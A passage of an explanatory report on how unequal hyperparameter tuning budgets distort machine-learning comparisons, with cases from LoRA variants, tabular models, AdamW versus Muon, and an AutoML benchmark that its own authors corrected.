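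GPU-hours on different chips aren't comparable either, since an hour on a new GPU can do several times as much work as an hour on an old one. CVPR therefore let authors report floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs, instead of hours. The form gives this formula:

training FLOPs = FLOPs per forward pass × training examples × epochs × 3.

A forward pass calculates the model's output once, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. If a network needs 10 billion FLOPs for a forward pass on one image, training it for 100 epochs on a million images takes 10¹⁰ × 10⁶ × 100 × 3 = 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The factor of 3 allows for calculating the gradients and updating the weights.

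Calculating the number of operations from a formula removes the differences between chips but adds other sources of error. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation and some counts them as two, so a careless author can be wrong by a factor of two. More importantly, the formula covers only one training run, while an author who tried 50 settings used about 50 times as much compute.

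Even rough numbers would be useful if they included how many tuning trials each method received. When the developers of new optimizers copied AdamW's learning rate from GPT-3, a line such as "AdamW: no trials, settings from the GPT-3 paper" would have warned readers that the baseline was untuned, even without a precise count of GPU-hours.

Disclosure would have helped less with the weak matrix factorization baselines that Rendle and colleagues corrected. Trial counts can show that methods received unequal effort, but not that they were tuned with unequal skill, and these baselines were weak largely because researchers lacked experience with the method. A paper could have reported a large search for the baseline and still have missed the good settings.

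Readers also have to use what authors disclose, and Ritzert's study of graph learning suggests that they often don't. Many papers used worse scores for a method than those already public. The problem was milder for datasets with a maintained leaderboard, so trial counts would probably be more useful in a shared database than in individual papers' appendices.

### Disclosing budgets or capping them

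*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) argues that a method's apparent success depends heavily on which benchmarks researchers choose. It also proposes capping the tuning budget, a stronger remedy for uneven tuning than disclosure. With a cap, readers wouldn't have to correct the results themselves, and a group with 500 GPUs couldn't win just by running more trials.

Enforcing a cap is the main difficulty. Running the trials centrally, as AlgoPerf does, takes too much compute for a conference to do it for every paper. If each of CVPR's 16,092 submissions needed as much compute as IADR's listed runs, repeating every submission's runs once would take about 4.6 million GPU-hours and cost roughly $9 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Repeating the tuning searches as well could take ten times as much compute. By comparison, filling in Section 2 of the CVPR form takes 10 to 15 minutes.

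A cap on tuning that relies on the authors' word is no easier to verify than a disclosed number. Breaking the cap is also more tempting than misreporting the number, because an honest author who ran 30 trials under a limit of 20 would have to discard some of them, but under disclosure would only have to report all 30. Even the AlgoPerf benchmark can't cap the tuning that entrants do before they submit.

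A cap also forces everyone to accept the same budget. Results from a 20-trial limit don't show which method a company should use for a $10 million training run, and they may mislead people who can run only three trials. If authors instead publish the search space and the score of every trial, each reader can calculate each method's expected best score for their own budget, whether that is three trials or 50.

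Disclosure works best when the authors used random search. The best-of-*n* formula doesn't apply to an adaptive search, because its trials aren't independent, so the authors would have to repeat the whole search several times to show what a typical user could expect from it. Disclosure also can't make up for too few trials of the baseline, because readers can't tell from five scores what 50 trials would have achieved. They would at least know that the comparison at 50 trials was missing, and someone with enough compute could run the other 45.

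## Do new methods still win when the baseline is tuned?

A paper's account of its tuning can show that nobody tuned the baseline, but finding out whether that mattered requires running the missing trials. Several groups have done this for methods that looked like clear improvements when they came out. If the improvements disappear, the simpler method may be the better choice even for people with plenty of compute. If some improvement remains, uneven tuning exaggerated the progress but didn't change which method is best.

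### LoRA and its variants

Language models often need fine-tuning for a particular job, and updating all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper alternative, which freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices alongside each large one. If *W* is a weight matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, LoRA adds a matrix *B* with *m* rows and *r* columns, and a matrix *A* with *r* rows and *n* columns. For an input *x*, the output becomes

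*h* = *Wx* + (α/*r*)*BAx*,

where α is a scaling constant and *r*, called the rank, is small. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096 and the rank is 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *B* starts at zero, so fine-tuning begins from exactly the pretrained model.

Researchers have since published dozens of variants of LoRA. PiSSA starts *A* and *B* from the most important directions in *W* (its top singular vectors), while MiLoRA starts them from the least important. LoRA-GA sets their starting values using the gradient on the new task. DoRA trains the size and direction of the weights separately. The reported gains were large. PiSSA reported about 10% higher accuracy on school maths problems, DoRA reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense reasoning, and LoFT, a later variant, reported another 40.0% over DoRA.

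*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) checked how 64 papers on LoRA variants had tuned plain LoRA. Of these, 46 used a fixed learning rate in the comparison, and only one varied the learning rate, batch size and rank. The count is strict, because a paper had to try at least three learning rates for plain LoRA to qualify as tuning it, and any tuning on older types of language model was ignored. But the count may also be too generous in places, because many papers that tuned reported only the final score, so readers can't tell whether the search range included the best setting.

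Lee and colleagues then tuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. They tried four learning rates for every factor of ten, over a range wide enough to include the rate at which each method performed best. They used four models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters and, in some experiments, also varied batch size and rank. Two of the comparisons included all ten methods, and most of the others included plain LoRA and four variants.

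On maths problems with the smallest model, the ten methods' best scores fell within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Their best learning rates, however, differed by a factor of 18 or more. The next table shows the accuracy of four of the methods on maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter model, at a batch size of 64:

| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA | DoRA | MiLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% | 9.2% | 11.3% |
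| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 19.6% |
| 0.00036 | 19.7% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% | 19.9% | 17.9% |

PiSSA appears 50% better than LoRA when both use a learning rate of 0.00002, but LoRA appears 28% better when both use 0.0011. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points.

The gaps were somewhat larger elsewhere, reaching 2.15 points on a coding task at rank 4, but were always far smaller than originally claimed. The order of the methods also changed with the rank. On the maths task, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, but led by 0.33 points at rank 256.

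These experiments can't rule out small advantages. Each score in the table is an average of three runs, and at their best learning rates both LoRA and PiSSA had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.6, so a true lead of one point could easily go unnoticed, but a true lead of ten points would have been obvious. When Lee and colleagues also tuned the batch size, plain LoRA came last of the five methods on this task, 0.52 points behind the best.

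#### Why the best learning rates differ

The best learning rate depends on how sharply the loss curves. Suppose that the loss near its minimum is ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λθ, so one step with learning rate η changes the distance to

θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ.

On a loss with curvature λ, a learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step. Above 2/λ, each step lands farther from the minimum and training diverges. A method that starts where the loss is ten times as curved should therefore need a learning rate about ten times lower.

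Lee and colleagues estimated the curvature at the start of training and found that variants with higher curvature than plain LoRA had lower best learning rates. PiSSA started with about ten times the curvature, and its best learning rate was ten times lower. LoRA-GA and another variant, OLoRA, started with up to 100 times the curvature, but their best learning rates were only 18 times lower, so curvature predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size. Plain LoRA starts with low curvature because *B* is zero, and changing *A* therefore has no effect at first. It needs a high learning rate to make progress, so a low default hurts it more than it hurts PiSSA or LoRA-GA.

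#### The January study

A month earlier, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) had reached a similar conclusion from a larger set of methods. He and colleagues tested 20 variants from leading conferences on an 8-billion-parameter model, with eight learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. At the lowest rate, LoRA-GA solved 64.06% of school maths problems and plain LoRA 52.82%. Both methods improved at higher rates, but plain LoRA improved more. At the best rate, plain LoRA reached 75.51%, and the top variant, LoRA+, reached 75.59%. That 0.08-point lead is about one problem in a test of 1,319, and each setting was run only once. On a coding test, only two variants scored higher than plain LoRA, both by small margins.

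Some of the variants also need more memory or training time per trial. Measurements by He and colleagues showed 75% more memory use for standard DoRA, and LoRAMoE, which combines several sets of small matrices, took nearly eight times as long to train as plain LoRA.

Some variants may still be worth using. Lee and colleagues didn't test LoRA-One, but they note that its developers reported a lead of about 2% over plain LoRA after a full search of learning rates. Other variants are meant to help the model retain more of what it knew before, which accuracy on the new task doesn't measure. PiSSA is also less sensitive to bad settings in some cases. On a 7-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.0011, it still scored about 27% on both maths and coding, while each of the other methods fell to nearly zero on at least one of them. This could matter to someone who can run only one or two trials.

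### Image classifiers trained on little data

*Tune It or Don't Use It* (Brigato, Barz and colleagues, 2021) found much weaker baselines when it examined methods for classifying images from only a few dozen labelled examples per class. It compared eight specialized methods with an ordinary neural network on six datasets, including satellite images, skin lesions and medieval handwriting. Brigato and colleagues ran 100 or 250 tuning trials per method on each dataset, stopping poor ones early, and then trained each method ten times with its best settings.

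The ordinary network averaged 67.9% across the six datasets, ahead of seven of the eight specialized methods. The exception was Harmonic Networks, which build their image filters from fixed wave patterns and averaged 68.7%.

For three of the methods, the original papers had used a similar dataset and network, so it is possible to compare the leads they reported with the leads after tuning:

| Method | Baseline in the original paper | Lead in the original paper | Tuned baseline | Lead after tuning |
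|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Hybrid Networks | 46.5% | about 8 points | 58.2% | −4.0 points |
| Harmonic Networks | 52.2% | about 6 points | 58.2% | −1.7 points |
| Full Convolution | 26.4% | about 5 points | 45.0% | −8.4 points |

The comparison is rough because the groups drew different random samples of images. For the first two methods, Brigato and colleagues also used a slightly harder test set that excludes copies of training images. Still, the baselines rose by 6 to 19 points. The scores of Deep Hybrid Networks and Harmonic Networks fell by about 0.5 and 2 points, which suggests that their developers had already tuned them well.

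The original baselines did badly because they used default settings that suit large datasets. With 50 images per class, a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001 gave about 46% accuracy, while the best combination gave about 58%. Small datasets need much stronger regularization, and the best weight decay varied more than fortyfold across the six datasets. Tuning only the learning rate, which was nearly enough for LoRA, would have left these baselines weak.

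Harmonic Networks did better overall than their result in the table. They lost to the ordinary network on that dataset, but beat it on four of the other five by 0.8 to 3.2 points.

### Earlier cases

One of the best-known earlier results of this kind concerns the LSTM, the network Merity later used for his one-GPU language model. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) retuned the LSTM alongside two newer designs that had apparently beaten it. According to Lee and colleagues, the newer designs owed their advantage to more careful tuning, and the standard LSTM performed best when all three had a fair hyperparameter search.

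Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) did the same for image generators in *Are GANs Created Equal?* A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains one network to produce images and another to tell them apart from real ones. Researchers had proposed many changes to the original design, but with enough tuning and repeated runs, most versions reached similar scores and none consistently beat the original.

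Recommender systems predict what a user will like. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) examined 18 neural recommendation methods from leading conferences and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, could often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat those simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

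Developers of new optimizers also compared them against an untuned baseline, AdamW with settings copied from GPT-3. In this case, though, some of the new optimizers kept a smaller lead after AdamW was tuned.

### Trees and neural networks on tables

Researchers have spent years comparing neural networks with established methods on tabular data, and the answer has changed more than once. Tabular data, such as a bank's customer records, has a row for each case and a column for each kind of fact. The established methods use decision trees, which make a prediction by applying a series of tests to a row. The strongest usually rely on gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Developers of neural networks for tabular data have repeatedly claimed to match or beat these tree-based methods.

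Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, ran about 400 random trials for each method on each of 45 datasets. They started with the default settings, then reshuffled the order of the trials 15 times to estimate the score after any number of them. Tree-based methods scored higher than the newer neural networks at every number of trials, and the gap was still wide after hundreds. Measuring tuning in trials rather than time favored the neural networks, because their trials generally took longer.

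Grinsztajn and colleagues then altered the data to find out why. When they smoothed the training targets so that similar rows had similar answers, the trees became much less accurate, but the neural networks' accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the real patterns have jagged parts and that the networks had already been missing them. Useless columns, which are common in tables, also reduced the networks' accuracy more than the trees'. These explanations make it less likely that the trees won only because the networks had a poor search space. But the main results cover only training sets of up to 10,000 rows, with no missing values.

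#### Better networks and better use of trials

By 2025 there were stronger neural networks to test. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It tested most models with their default settings and 200 randomly chosen ones. Where possible, the models' developers helped choose the search spaces.

CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method, came first when only the best trial was kept. When the predictions of models from several trials were averaged, with weights chosen to suit the validation data, CatBoost fell to fourth, behind the neural networks TabM and RealMLP and another tree method, LightGBM.

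Both rankings used the same number of trials, so the winner depended on what the researchers did with the trials afterwards. Someone who keeps only the best model will prefer CatBoost, while someone who can run several models for every prediction may prefer TabM. But *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (2026) reports that averaging the models' predictions added almost nothing on tables of physics data.

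#### Pretrained models that need no tuning

The newest competitors are tabular foundation models, neural networks already trained on many other tables. A user gives the model labelled rows and the rows to predict, and it fills in the missing labels without changing its weights. In the TabArena tests, one of these models, TabPFNv2, led by a large margin on the 33 datasets small enough for it, all with at most 10,000 training rows.

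*Beyond IID* (2026) extends the comparison to 142 datasets with 100 to 1 million training rows. It compares three untuned pretrained models with eight conventional ones, each tuned with 25 random trials. At least one pretrained model clearly beat all the conventional ones on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. The pretrained models lost on the remaining 42 datasets.

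The pretrained models tended to do badly on datasets with more than 100,000 training rows and on datasets that required predictions for groups missing from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. They also looked weak at predicting the future from the past, but this seems to be mostly an effect of size, since 57% of the datasets that tested this had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the rest.

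These results probably make the pretrained models look a little better than they should on small tables. With 25 random trials, a conventional model has a 72% chance of finding a setting in the best 5% of its search space, whereas the 200 trials in the TabArena tests make this almost certain. Several *Beyond IID* researchers also helped develop the pretrained models, and four work for a company that sells such models. But one researcher helped develop RealMLP, a conventional competitor, and the paper clearly reports where the pretrained models fail. Its results for grouped data may even understate how well pretrained models perform, because one of them, TabPFN-2.6, improved substantially when the researchers turned off their standard data preparation.

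As of late 2026, an untuned pretrained model is a good first choice for tables with up to 100,000 rows, and tuned trees or conventional neural networks are better for larger tables and unfamiliar groups. The size limit may already be out of date. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes newer pretrained models and cites several others, including TabFM and NVIDIA Kumo Tabular.

This counts against the view that a small budget favours the simpler method. A pretrained model has far more parts than a set of decision trees and took much more compute to create, but the user doesn't have to train or tune it. Users with the smallest tuning budgets therefore have the most reason to choose it. However, these models are slow to make predictions. TabDPT, for example, would have needed 8 million passes through the network for a dataset with a million rows, so the researchers didn't run it on the largest tables.

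### Are re-evaluations a biased sample?

Researchers who retune a baseline usually have a reason to suspect it was poorly tuned. They may also find it easier to publish a surprising failure than a confirmation. Suppose 100 new methods come out and 30 of them owe their lead entirely to tuning. If researchers re-evaluate the 20 most suspicious and 15 fail, readers will see a failure rate of 75%, although the true rate is 30%.

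This problem affects some of the studies less. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues examined the relevant papers from a set of conferences instead of picking doubtful ones. The study by He and colleagues tested 20 LoRA variants, and the team had little reason to want them to fail, since He and Ye had helped develop a variant of their own, GoRA. To keep the search manageable, Lee and colleagues tested a narrower selection that left out variants that add several structural hyperparameters, so their results are weak evidence about the most complex variants.

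The broad benchmarks are less prone to this bias, because their organizers choose strong methods instead of suspicious claims. New methods also do better in them. Pretrained models now win on most small tables, and Muon beats AdamW in some careful comparisons that use equal amounts of data. But these benchmarks have the opposite bias, because organizers usually include only methods that already look promising. We therefore don't know what share of all published improvements would hold up against a properly tuned baseline. The survey of 64 LoRA papers comes closest to a representative sample, but it shows only how many claims lacked a proper test, and doesn't establish how many were false.

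Re-evaluations can also be unfair to the new methods. Lee and colleagues took the settings they didn't tune mostly from PiSSA's code. The original DoRA and MiLoRA experiments had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, so both variants may have lost some accuracy. PiSSA didn't come out ahead even with the advantage of its own settings. The re-evaluation by He and colleagues handled dropout more carefully, turning it off for nearly every method after finding that it cut LoRA-GA's score from 72.0% to 51.3%.

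Brigato and colleagues chose the number of passes through the data and the early-stopping rules in preliminary experiments with the ordinary network, which may have favoured that network. They also tested the Dual Selective Kernel Networks method without its special loss functions, because they couldn't work out from the paper how to implement them. Its score of 64.6% is therefore weak evidence about what its developers could achieve. Consulting the developers, as Erickson and colleagues did, is fairer to a new method, though it takes time and some developers won't reply.

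As with the film-rating benchmark, a stronger baseline alone doesn't prove that a new method has no advantage. But Brigato and colleagues probably did tune Full Convolution well, because their version scored about 5 points higher than the original paper's. It still finished 8 points behind the baseline.

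## What counts as an equal tuning budget?

When He and colleagues tried the same eight learning rates for every LoRA variant, LoRAMoE used nearly eight times as much compute as plain LoRA because each trial took that much longer. With equal GPU-hours, plain LoRA would have had nearly eight trials for every one of LoRAMoE's. Either comparison could be called fair, as could giving each method equal training data or equal care, and the choice between these rules can change which method wins.

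### AdamW and Muon on four small workloads

Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, compared AdamW with Muon under several of these rules. They trained two small language models, with 17.7 and 33.6 million parameters, and an image classifier with 2.7 million. They used two training sets for the classifier, one with the same number of images in each class and a "long-tailed" one in which the most common class had about 100 times as many images as the rarest.

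For each workload, they tried 23 settings of each optimizer in training runs a fifth of the full length. They then trained the best setting in full with five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a run, such as the starting weights). Each AdamW run had a matching Muon run with the same seed.

Their main measure is the average validation loss over a run, which rewards learning quickly as well as finishing well. If *L*(*x*) is the loss after an amount *x* of data or time, the average up to a limit *H* is

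(1/*H*) ∫₀^*H* *L*(*x*) d*x*.

The table shows how much lower Muon's average loss was than AdamW's. A negative number means that AdamW did better.

| Workload | Equal data | Equal time | Muon's speed relative to AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7 million parameters | 3.3% | −7.0% | 38% |
| Language, 33.6 million parameters | 4.5% | −3.4% | 47% |
| Images, balanced | 17.0% | 19.7% | 34% |
| Images, long-tailed | 22.4% | 22.3% | 41% |

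With equal data, Muon beat AdamW on every workload. It also had the lower loss on the final test data in all 20 pairs of runs, and the average gap ranged from 5% to 26% across workloads. With equal time, Muon still won on images but lost on language. It processed data less than half as fast as AdamW, and its advantage on language was too small to make up for that.

Muon was slow because its optimizer step took 56% to 70% of the training time, compared with 6% to 9% for AdamW. Jordan and colleagues put the extra time at under 3%, but Akhtar and colleagues used small batches of text, so the optimizer ran often relative to the rest of the work. They also used Muon's reference code, which isn't optimized for speed. In a single test on the larger language model, cutting the Newton–Schulz iteration from five rounds to three reduced training time by 22% and raised the average loss by only 0.7%.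 Better code or larger batches could therefore change which optimizer wins at equal training time, even if Muon learned the same amount from each batch.

The equal-time results also depend on when the runs end. Akhtar and colleagues compared scores at the time AdamW finished, when Muon was less than halfway through its run. In the language experiments, Muon's learning rate was still above 60% of its peak. A Muon run planned to end then would have lowered its learning rate by that time and, judging from Wen and colleagues' findings, probably scored better. AdamW's lead on the larger language model was only 0.7% at that point, which could be due to chance, so a properly planned Muon run might have reversed the result.

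The early stop may have helped Muon on images. On the balanced images, Muon's validation loss was 40% lower than AdamW's when AdamW finished, but its test loss was only 12% lower once both had completed their runs. This implies that Muon's loss rose from about 1.7 to about 2.5 after AdamW finished, which is a sign of overfitting. AdamW had made nearly three times as many passes over the images by the time it finished, so it had more opportunity to overfit. Comparing the best model each optimizer had produced by then would be a fairer test of speed.

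#### Equal numbers of trials

Akhtar and colleagues also used the 23 settings to estimate what would happen with less tuning. They shuffled the settings 10,000 times and calculated the regret after each number of trials. Regret is how much worse the best setting found so far is than the best of all 23. These are the averages over the four workloads:

| Settings tried | AdamW's regret | Muon's regret |
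|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

Regret measures each optimizer only against its own best result, so Muon can have higher regret and still win. If these averages applied to the language models, AdamW would be about 1% to 2% ahead at equal data when each optimizer gets one random setting, but Muon would lead when each gets five. This is a rough estimate, because regret probably differs between workloads and the tuning runs were short. On images, Muon's lead is large enough that it would stay ahead even with one setting.

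Equal numbers of trials also gave Muon more tuning time. On average, ten AdamW settings took about as long to test as four Muon settings. With that much time for each optimizer, AdamW's regret would be 0.09% and Muon's somewhat above 1.69%.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that trying equal numbers of settings doesn't guarantee that the searches cover the two search spaces equally well. They added 11 of the 23 settings after the initial search, partly in response to its results, so the regret figures describe this pool of settings and not a search from scratch. They chose the best settings with a single seed and ran everything on one A100 GPU. They say their timings don't show which optimizer would be faster for larger models or with optimized code.

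### What to count

The choice of unit affects other comparisons too. *On the Design Space of Discrete Diffusion Online Adaptation for Molecular Optimization* (2026) compares methods of searching for useful molecules, where a program called an oracle scores the candidates. The simplest method generates many candidates and keeps the best. It wins more often when the budget is measured in GPU-hours than in oracle calls, because it uses no GPU time to choose what to try next. If each score came from a $1,000 laboratory test, the number of calls would matter more than the GPU time.

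When language models choose the hyperparameters, running them between trials takes time. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) reports that these models can be competitive per trial and still make slower progress in wall-clock time.

Giving every trial the same time limit can favour small models, because larger models, like slower learning-rate schedules, need longer to show their advantage. When Pincha and colleagues raised their limit from 12 hours to 36 on one task from The Well and repeated the search, a different configuration won. The best model's error was about 22 times lower than the published scores with the 12-hour limit and about 104 times lower with the 36-hour limit. Both winning models were still improving when their time ran out.

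Giving every method the same number of trials can also mislead if that number is too small. Omi and colleagues studied methods that learn from recordings and found that, on robot control and navigation tasks, most of the improvement came within 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took longer to settle. A researcher who stops when the scores level off may therefore have good models but rank the methods incorrectly. On Atari games, however, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials.

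Repeating the same setting with more seeds doesn't solve this. For 92% of method-dataset combinations, the choice of hyperparameters mattered more than the seed. Someone with 20 runs per method will usually learn more from trying 15 settings and repeating the best a few times than from repeating one setting 20 times.

### Human attention

People can use the same number of trials very differently. In the user study *Black Magic in Deep Learning* (2020), participants tuned the same model on the same data, with the same random seed and GPUs. Even experts' results differed by up to 5% in accuracy. More experienced participants tended to get better results with less searching, while beginners often started with hyperparameters they could have left alone.

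Giving each method equal attention can also require using different settings. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compares harnesses, the software that lets a language model plan and carry out machine-learning projects. The researchers built one of them, Malena, so they describe the work they put into its rivals. They normally set the language model to its maximum reasoning effort. But with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model, the rival harness MLEvolve spent so long reasoning that it completed an average of only 18.5 search steps per run. Medium effort raised this to 62.8, so the researchers used it for that combination. Using maximum effort for every harness would have looked fair, and nobody would have noticed the problem without examining MLEvolve's runs.

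Human attention is hard to measure because an hour of an expert's time isn't equal to an hour of a beginner's. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which proposes a way to compare human-led and AI-run workflows, recommends accounting for attention alongside computing time, software licences and the text that language models process. Recording the hours spent on each method would at least reveal large differences.

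### A 60-second limit that wasn't

In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) describe how their own comparison went wrong. They tested Orcetra, their system for choosing and tuning models automatically (AutoML), against two established systems, FLAML and AutoGluon, on 513 tabular datasets with a limit of 60 seconds each. Orcetra won on 57.1% of them, AutoGluon on 21.6% and FLAML on 10.9%, and the rest were ties.

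The three systems treated the limit differently. Orcetra checked the time before starting to train a model but never interrupted training, so a model that it started in the 59th second could train until it finished, however long that took. The median run took 120 seconds for Orcetra, 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. One Orcetra run took over 22 minutes.

Zhang and Zhao also ran four datasets at once on the same machine, and every system tried to use all the processor cores. As a result, FLAML and AutoGluon trained fewer models, while Orcetra took longer.

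Orcetra had another unfair advantage. It scored every model on the test data and reported the best score, whereas its rivals chose a model using the training data and then tested it once.

Zhang and Zhao corrected both problems and reran 143 of the datasets. They gave each system an equal share of the processor cores and had a separate program stop Orcetra if it ran far over the limit. Orcetra now chose its model on validation data.

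| Share of the 143 datasets won | Orcetra | AutoGluon | FLAML | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparison | 59.4% | 19.6% | 11.2% | 9.8% |
| Corrected comparison | 34.3% | 27.3% | 28.0% | 10.5% |

Orcetra still had the most wins, but it beat FLAML only 73 to 62 and AutoGluon 68 to 62, and neither difference is statistically significant. The correction wasn't perfect, since Orcetra's median time was still 72 seconds.

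To separate the two causes, Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets in both ways. Orcetra got 37.5% of the wins when they chose on the test data and 32.7% when they chose on validation data. They therefore attribute 4.8 percentage points of the 25-point fall to the selection rule and most of the rest to unequal compute.

This breakdown is less certain than the overall result. In an earlier comparison with a 30-second limit, Orcetra and FLAML both took about 30 seconds at the median, and Orcetra still won on 78.4% of the datasets. That rate seems too high if choosing on the test data was worth only about 5 points. The effect may have been larger in the original searches because they probably tried several dozen models, while the corrected ones tried a median of only 16. Trying more models would have given Orcetra more chances to pick one that scored well by luck.

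Zhang and Zhao nearly made another mistake. After they added a new feature to Orcetra and reran 131 datasets, its wins rose from 70 to 91. But Orcetra never selected a model that used the feature. The machine had been busier during the second run, so FLAML and AutoGluon got less done within their time limits. Zhang and Zhao recommend reporting the time each system actually used, which would have revealed the main problem with almost no extra work.

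### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose every setting of a method has a true accuracy of 70%, but luck makes each measured score either 69% or 71%, with equal probability. One trial gives 70% on average. The best of two trials is 71% unless both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so it averages 70.5%. The best of five averages 70.9%. The reported score rises with the number of trials, although no setting is better than any other.

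Some of the improvement from a tuning search comes from finding better settings and some from luck. If researchers report the score they used to choose the settings, luck inflates the result more for the method with more trials.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, simulated the effect of the tuning budget in prompt tuning, in which people try different instructions for a language model and keep whichever works best. They gave two systems the same true accuracy of about 60% and tested every prompt on 500 questions. The best of 3 prompts scored 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. When the first system had 50 prompts and the second had 3, the first appeared to win 94% of the time. With 3 prompts each, it appeared to win 48% of the time.

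They also tuned prompts for eleven real language models on maths and law questions. On average, the best prompt scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on the questions used to choose it than a prompt chosen on half the questions scored on others. Luck probably accounts for most of this difference, though choosing with fewer questions also makes it harder to find the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues report larger gaps, averaging up to 3.1 points, but they compared the best prompt with a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts. Some of that gap exists because the best prompt really is better than the average one.

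A common formula gives a rough upper limit on this bonus. If the scores of *K* equally good settings have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the best score is too high by at most about

σ√(2 ln *K*).

For Orcetra's classification datasets, the formula gives a bonus of 1.30 percentage points, but Zhang and Zhao measured only 0.27. One reason for the difference is that all the models were scored on the same test examples. An unusually easy set of examples raises all the scores together, and only luck that differs between models affects which one is chosen. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about small leads than as an estimate of the bonus.

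#### When every method has the same advantage

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, asked how much tuning on the test data changes rankings. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks of images, text and simple signals. On each benchmark, they gave each of eight types of model 30 random trials, then repeated the procedure 30 times with different splits of the data.

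Tuning one model on the test data and its rivals on validation data let 18 of the 40 models overtake a rival. Tuning every model on the test data changed the rank of only 2 of the 40, and the best model on each benchmark stayed the same. It still inflated the scores, by about 0.1 percentage points on a large set of images and 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language task, but it raised all the models' scores by similar amounts, so their order changed little.

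This is reassuring for leaderboards where everyone has tuned on the same test data with similar effort, but it doesn't justify unequal tuning. Every model in the study had 30 trials, whereas the simulation of 50 prompts against 3 shows the effect of one side searching harder. Fregonara and colleagues also used only random search, and they caution that an adaptive search could fit the test data more closely.

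### Choosing a rule

*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) presents guidelines from COSEAL, a network of researchers who study how to choose and configure algorithms. Under these guidelines, a baseline should ideally get as much attention as the new method, whether people tune it by hand or automatically. The paper recommends identical tuning budgets and consistent decisions about search spaces, which should include the existing default settings. One of its examples of bad practice is a team that uses 80% of its compute to fine-tune its own method and leaves very little for the baselines.

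Eimer and colleagues also want every method to achieve its best possible performance, which can conflict with giving each method the same budget. In the experiments with AdamW and Muon, AdamW was 0.42% short of its best result with five trials, and Muon was 1.69% short. With ten trials, both were within 1%, so the conflict had almost disappeared. If one method is still improving when the shared budget runs out, researchers can report the results at that budget, then keep tuning both to see whether the ranking changes.

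The guidelines suggest that people who develop new tuning methods compare them with random search given 2, 4 or 10 times the resources. Suppose that a new method, using 30 trials, finds a setting in the best 5% of the search space 90% of the time. Random search succeeds 79% of the time with 30 trials and 95% of the time with 60, so the new method is better at an equal budget but worse than random search with twice the budget. Someone with twice as many machines could have a better chance of success in the same time by running random search on all of them. A new method would be much more impressive if it beat random search that had 10 times its resources.

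Researchers comparing a new method with a baseline could report the baseline's score with 1, 2, 4 and 10 times as many trials as the new method. If the new method's lead disappears when the baseline gets twice as many trials, and each baseline trial takes a tenth as much compute as one of the new method's, the baseline is the better choice at that budget.

The best rule depends on what the comparison is for:

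| Question | What to make equal |
|---|---|
| Which method learns most from limited data? | Training data, with each method well tuned |
| Which method gives the best model for the available compute? | Total GPU-hours on the same hardware, including tuning |
| Which method is easiest to tune? | Number of trials, with search spaces chosen in the same way |
| Did the researchers favour their own method? | Human attention |

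A hospital with 5,000 scans and plenty of GPUs should care most about equal data, and Muon's slowness would hardly matter to it. A start-up paying for every GPU-hour should care most about equal compute. AlgoPerf's external-tuning rules, which limit the number of trials, are less suitable for users with one GPU, who must run the trials one at a time.

For a general benchmark, total GPU-hours is usually the best measure of the tuning budget, because it includes both the number of trials and the compute each one needs. Its main weakness is that slow code can make a good method lose, as may have happened to Muon on language. Researchers can address this by also plotting results against the amount of training data, which takes no extra runs.

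## Can small experiments replace expensive tuning?

Counting total GPU-hours puts methods with long training runs at a disadvantage because each trial uses so much of the budget. Most of this disadvantage would disappear if researchers could use hyperparameter transfer, which means running the trials on a small version of the model and then converting the best settings for the large one.

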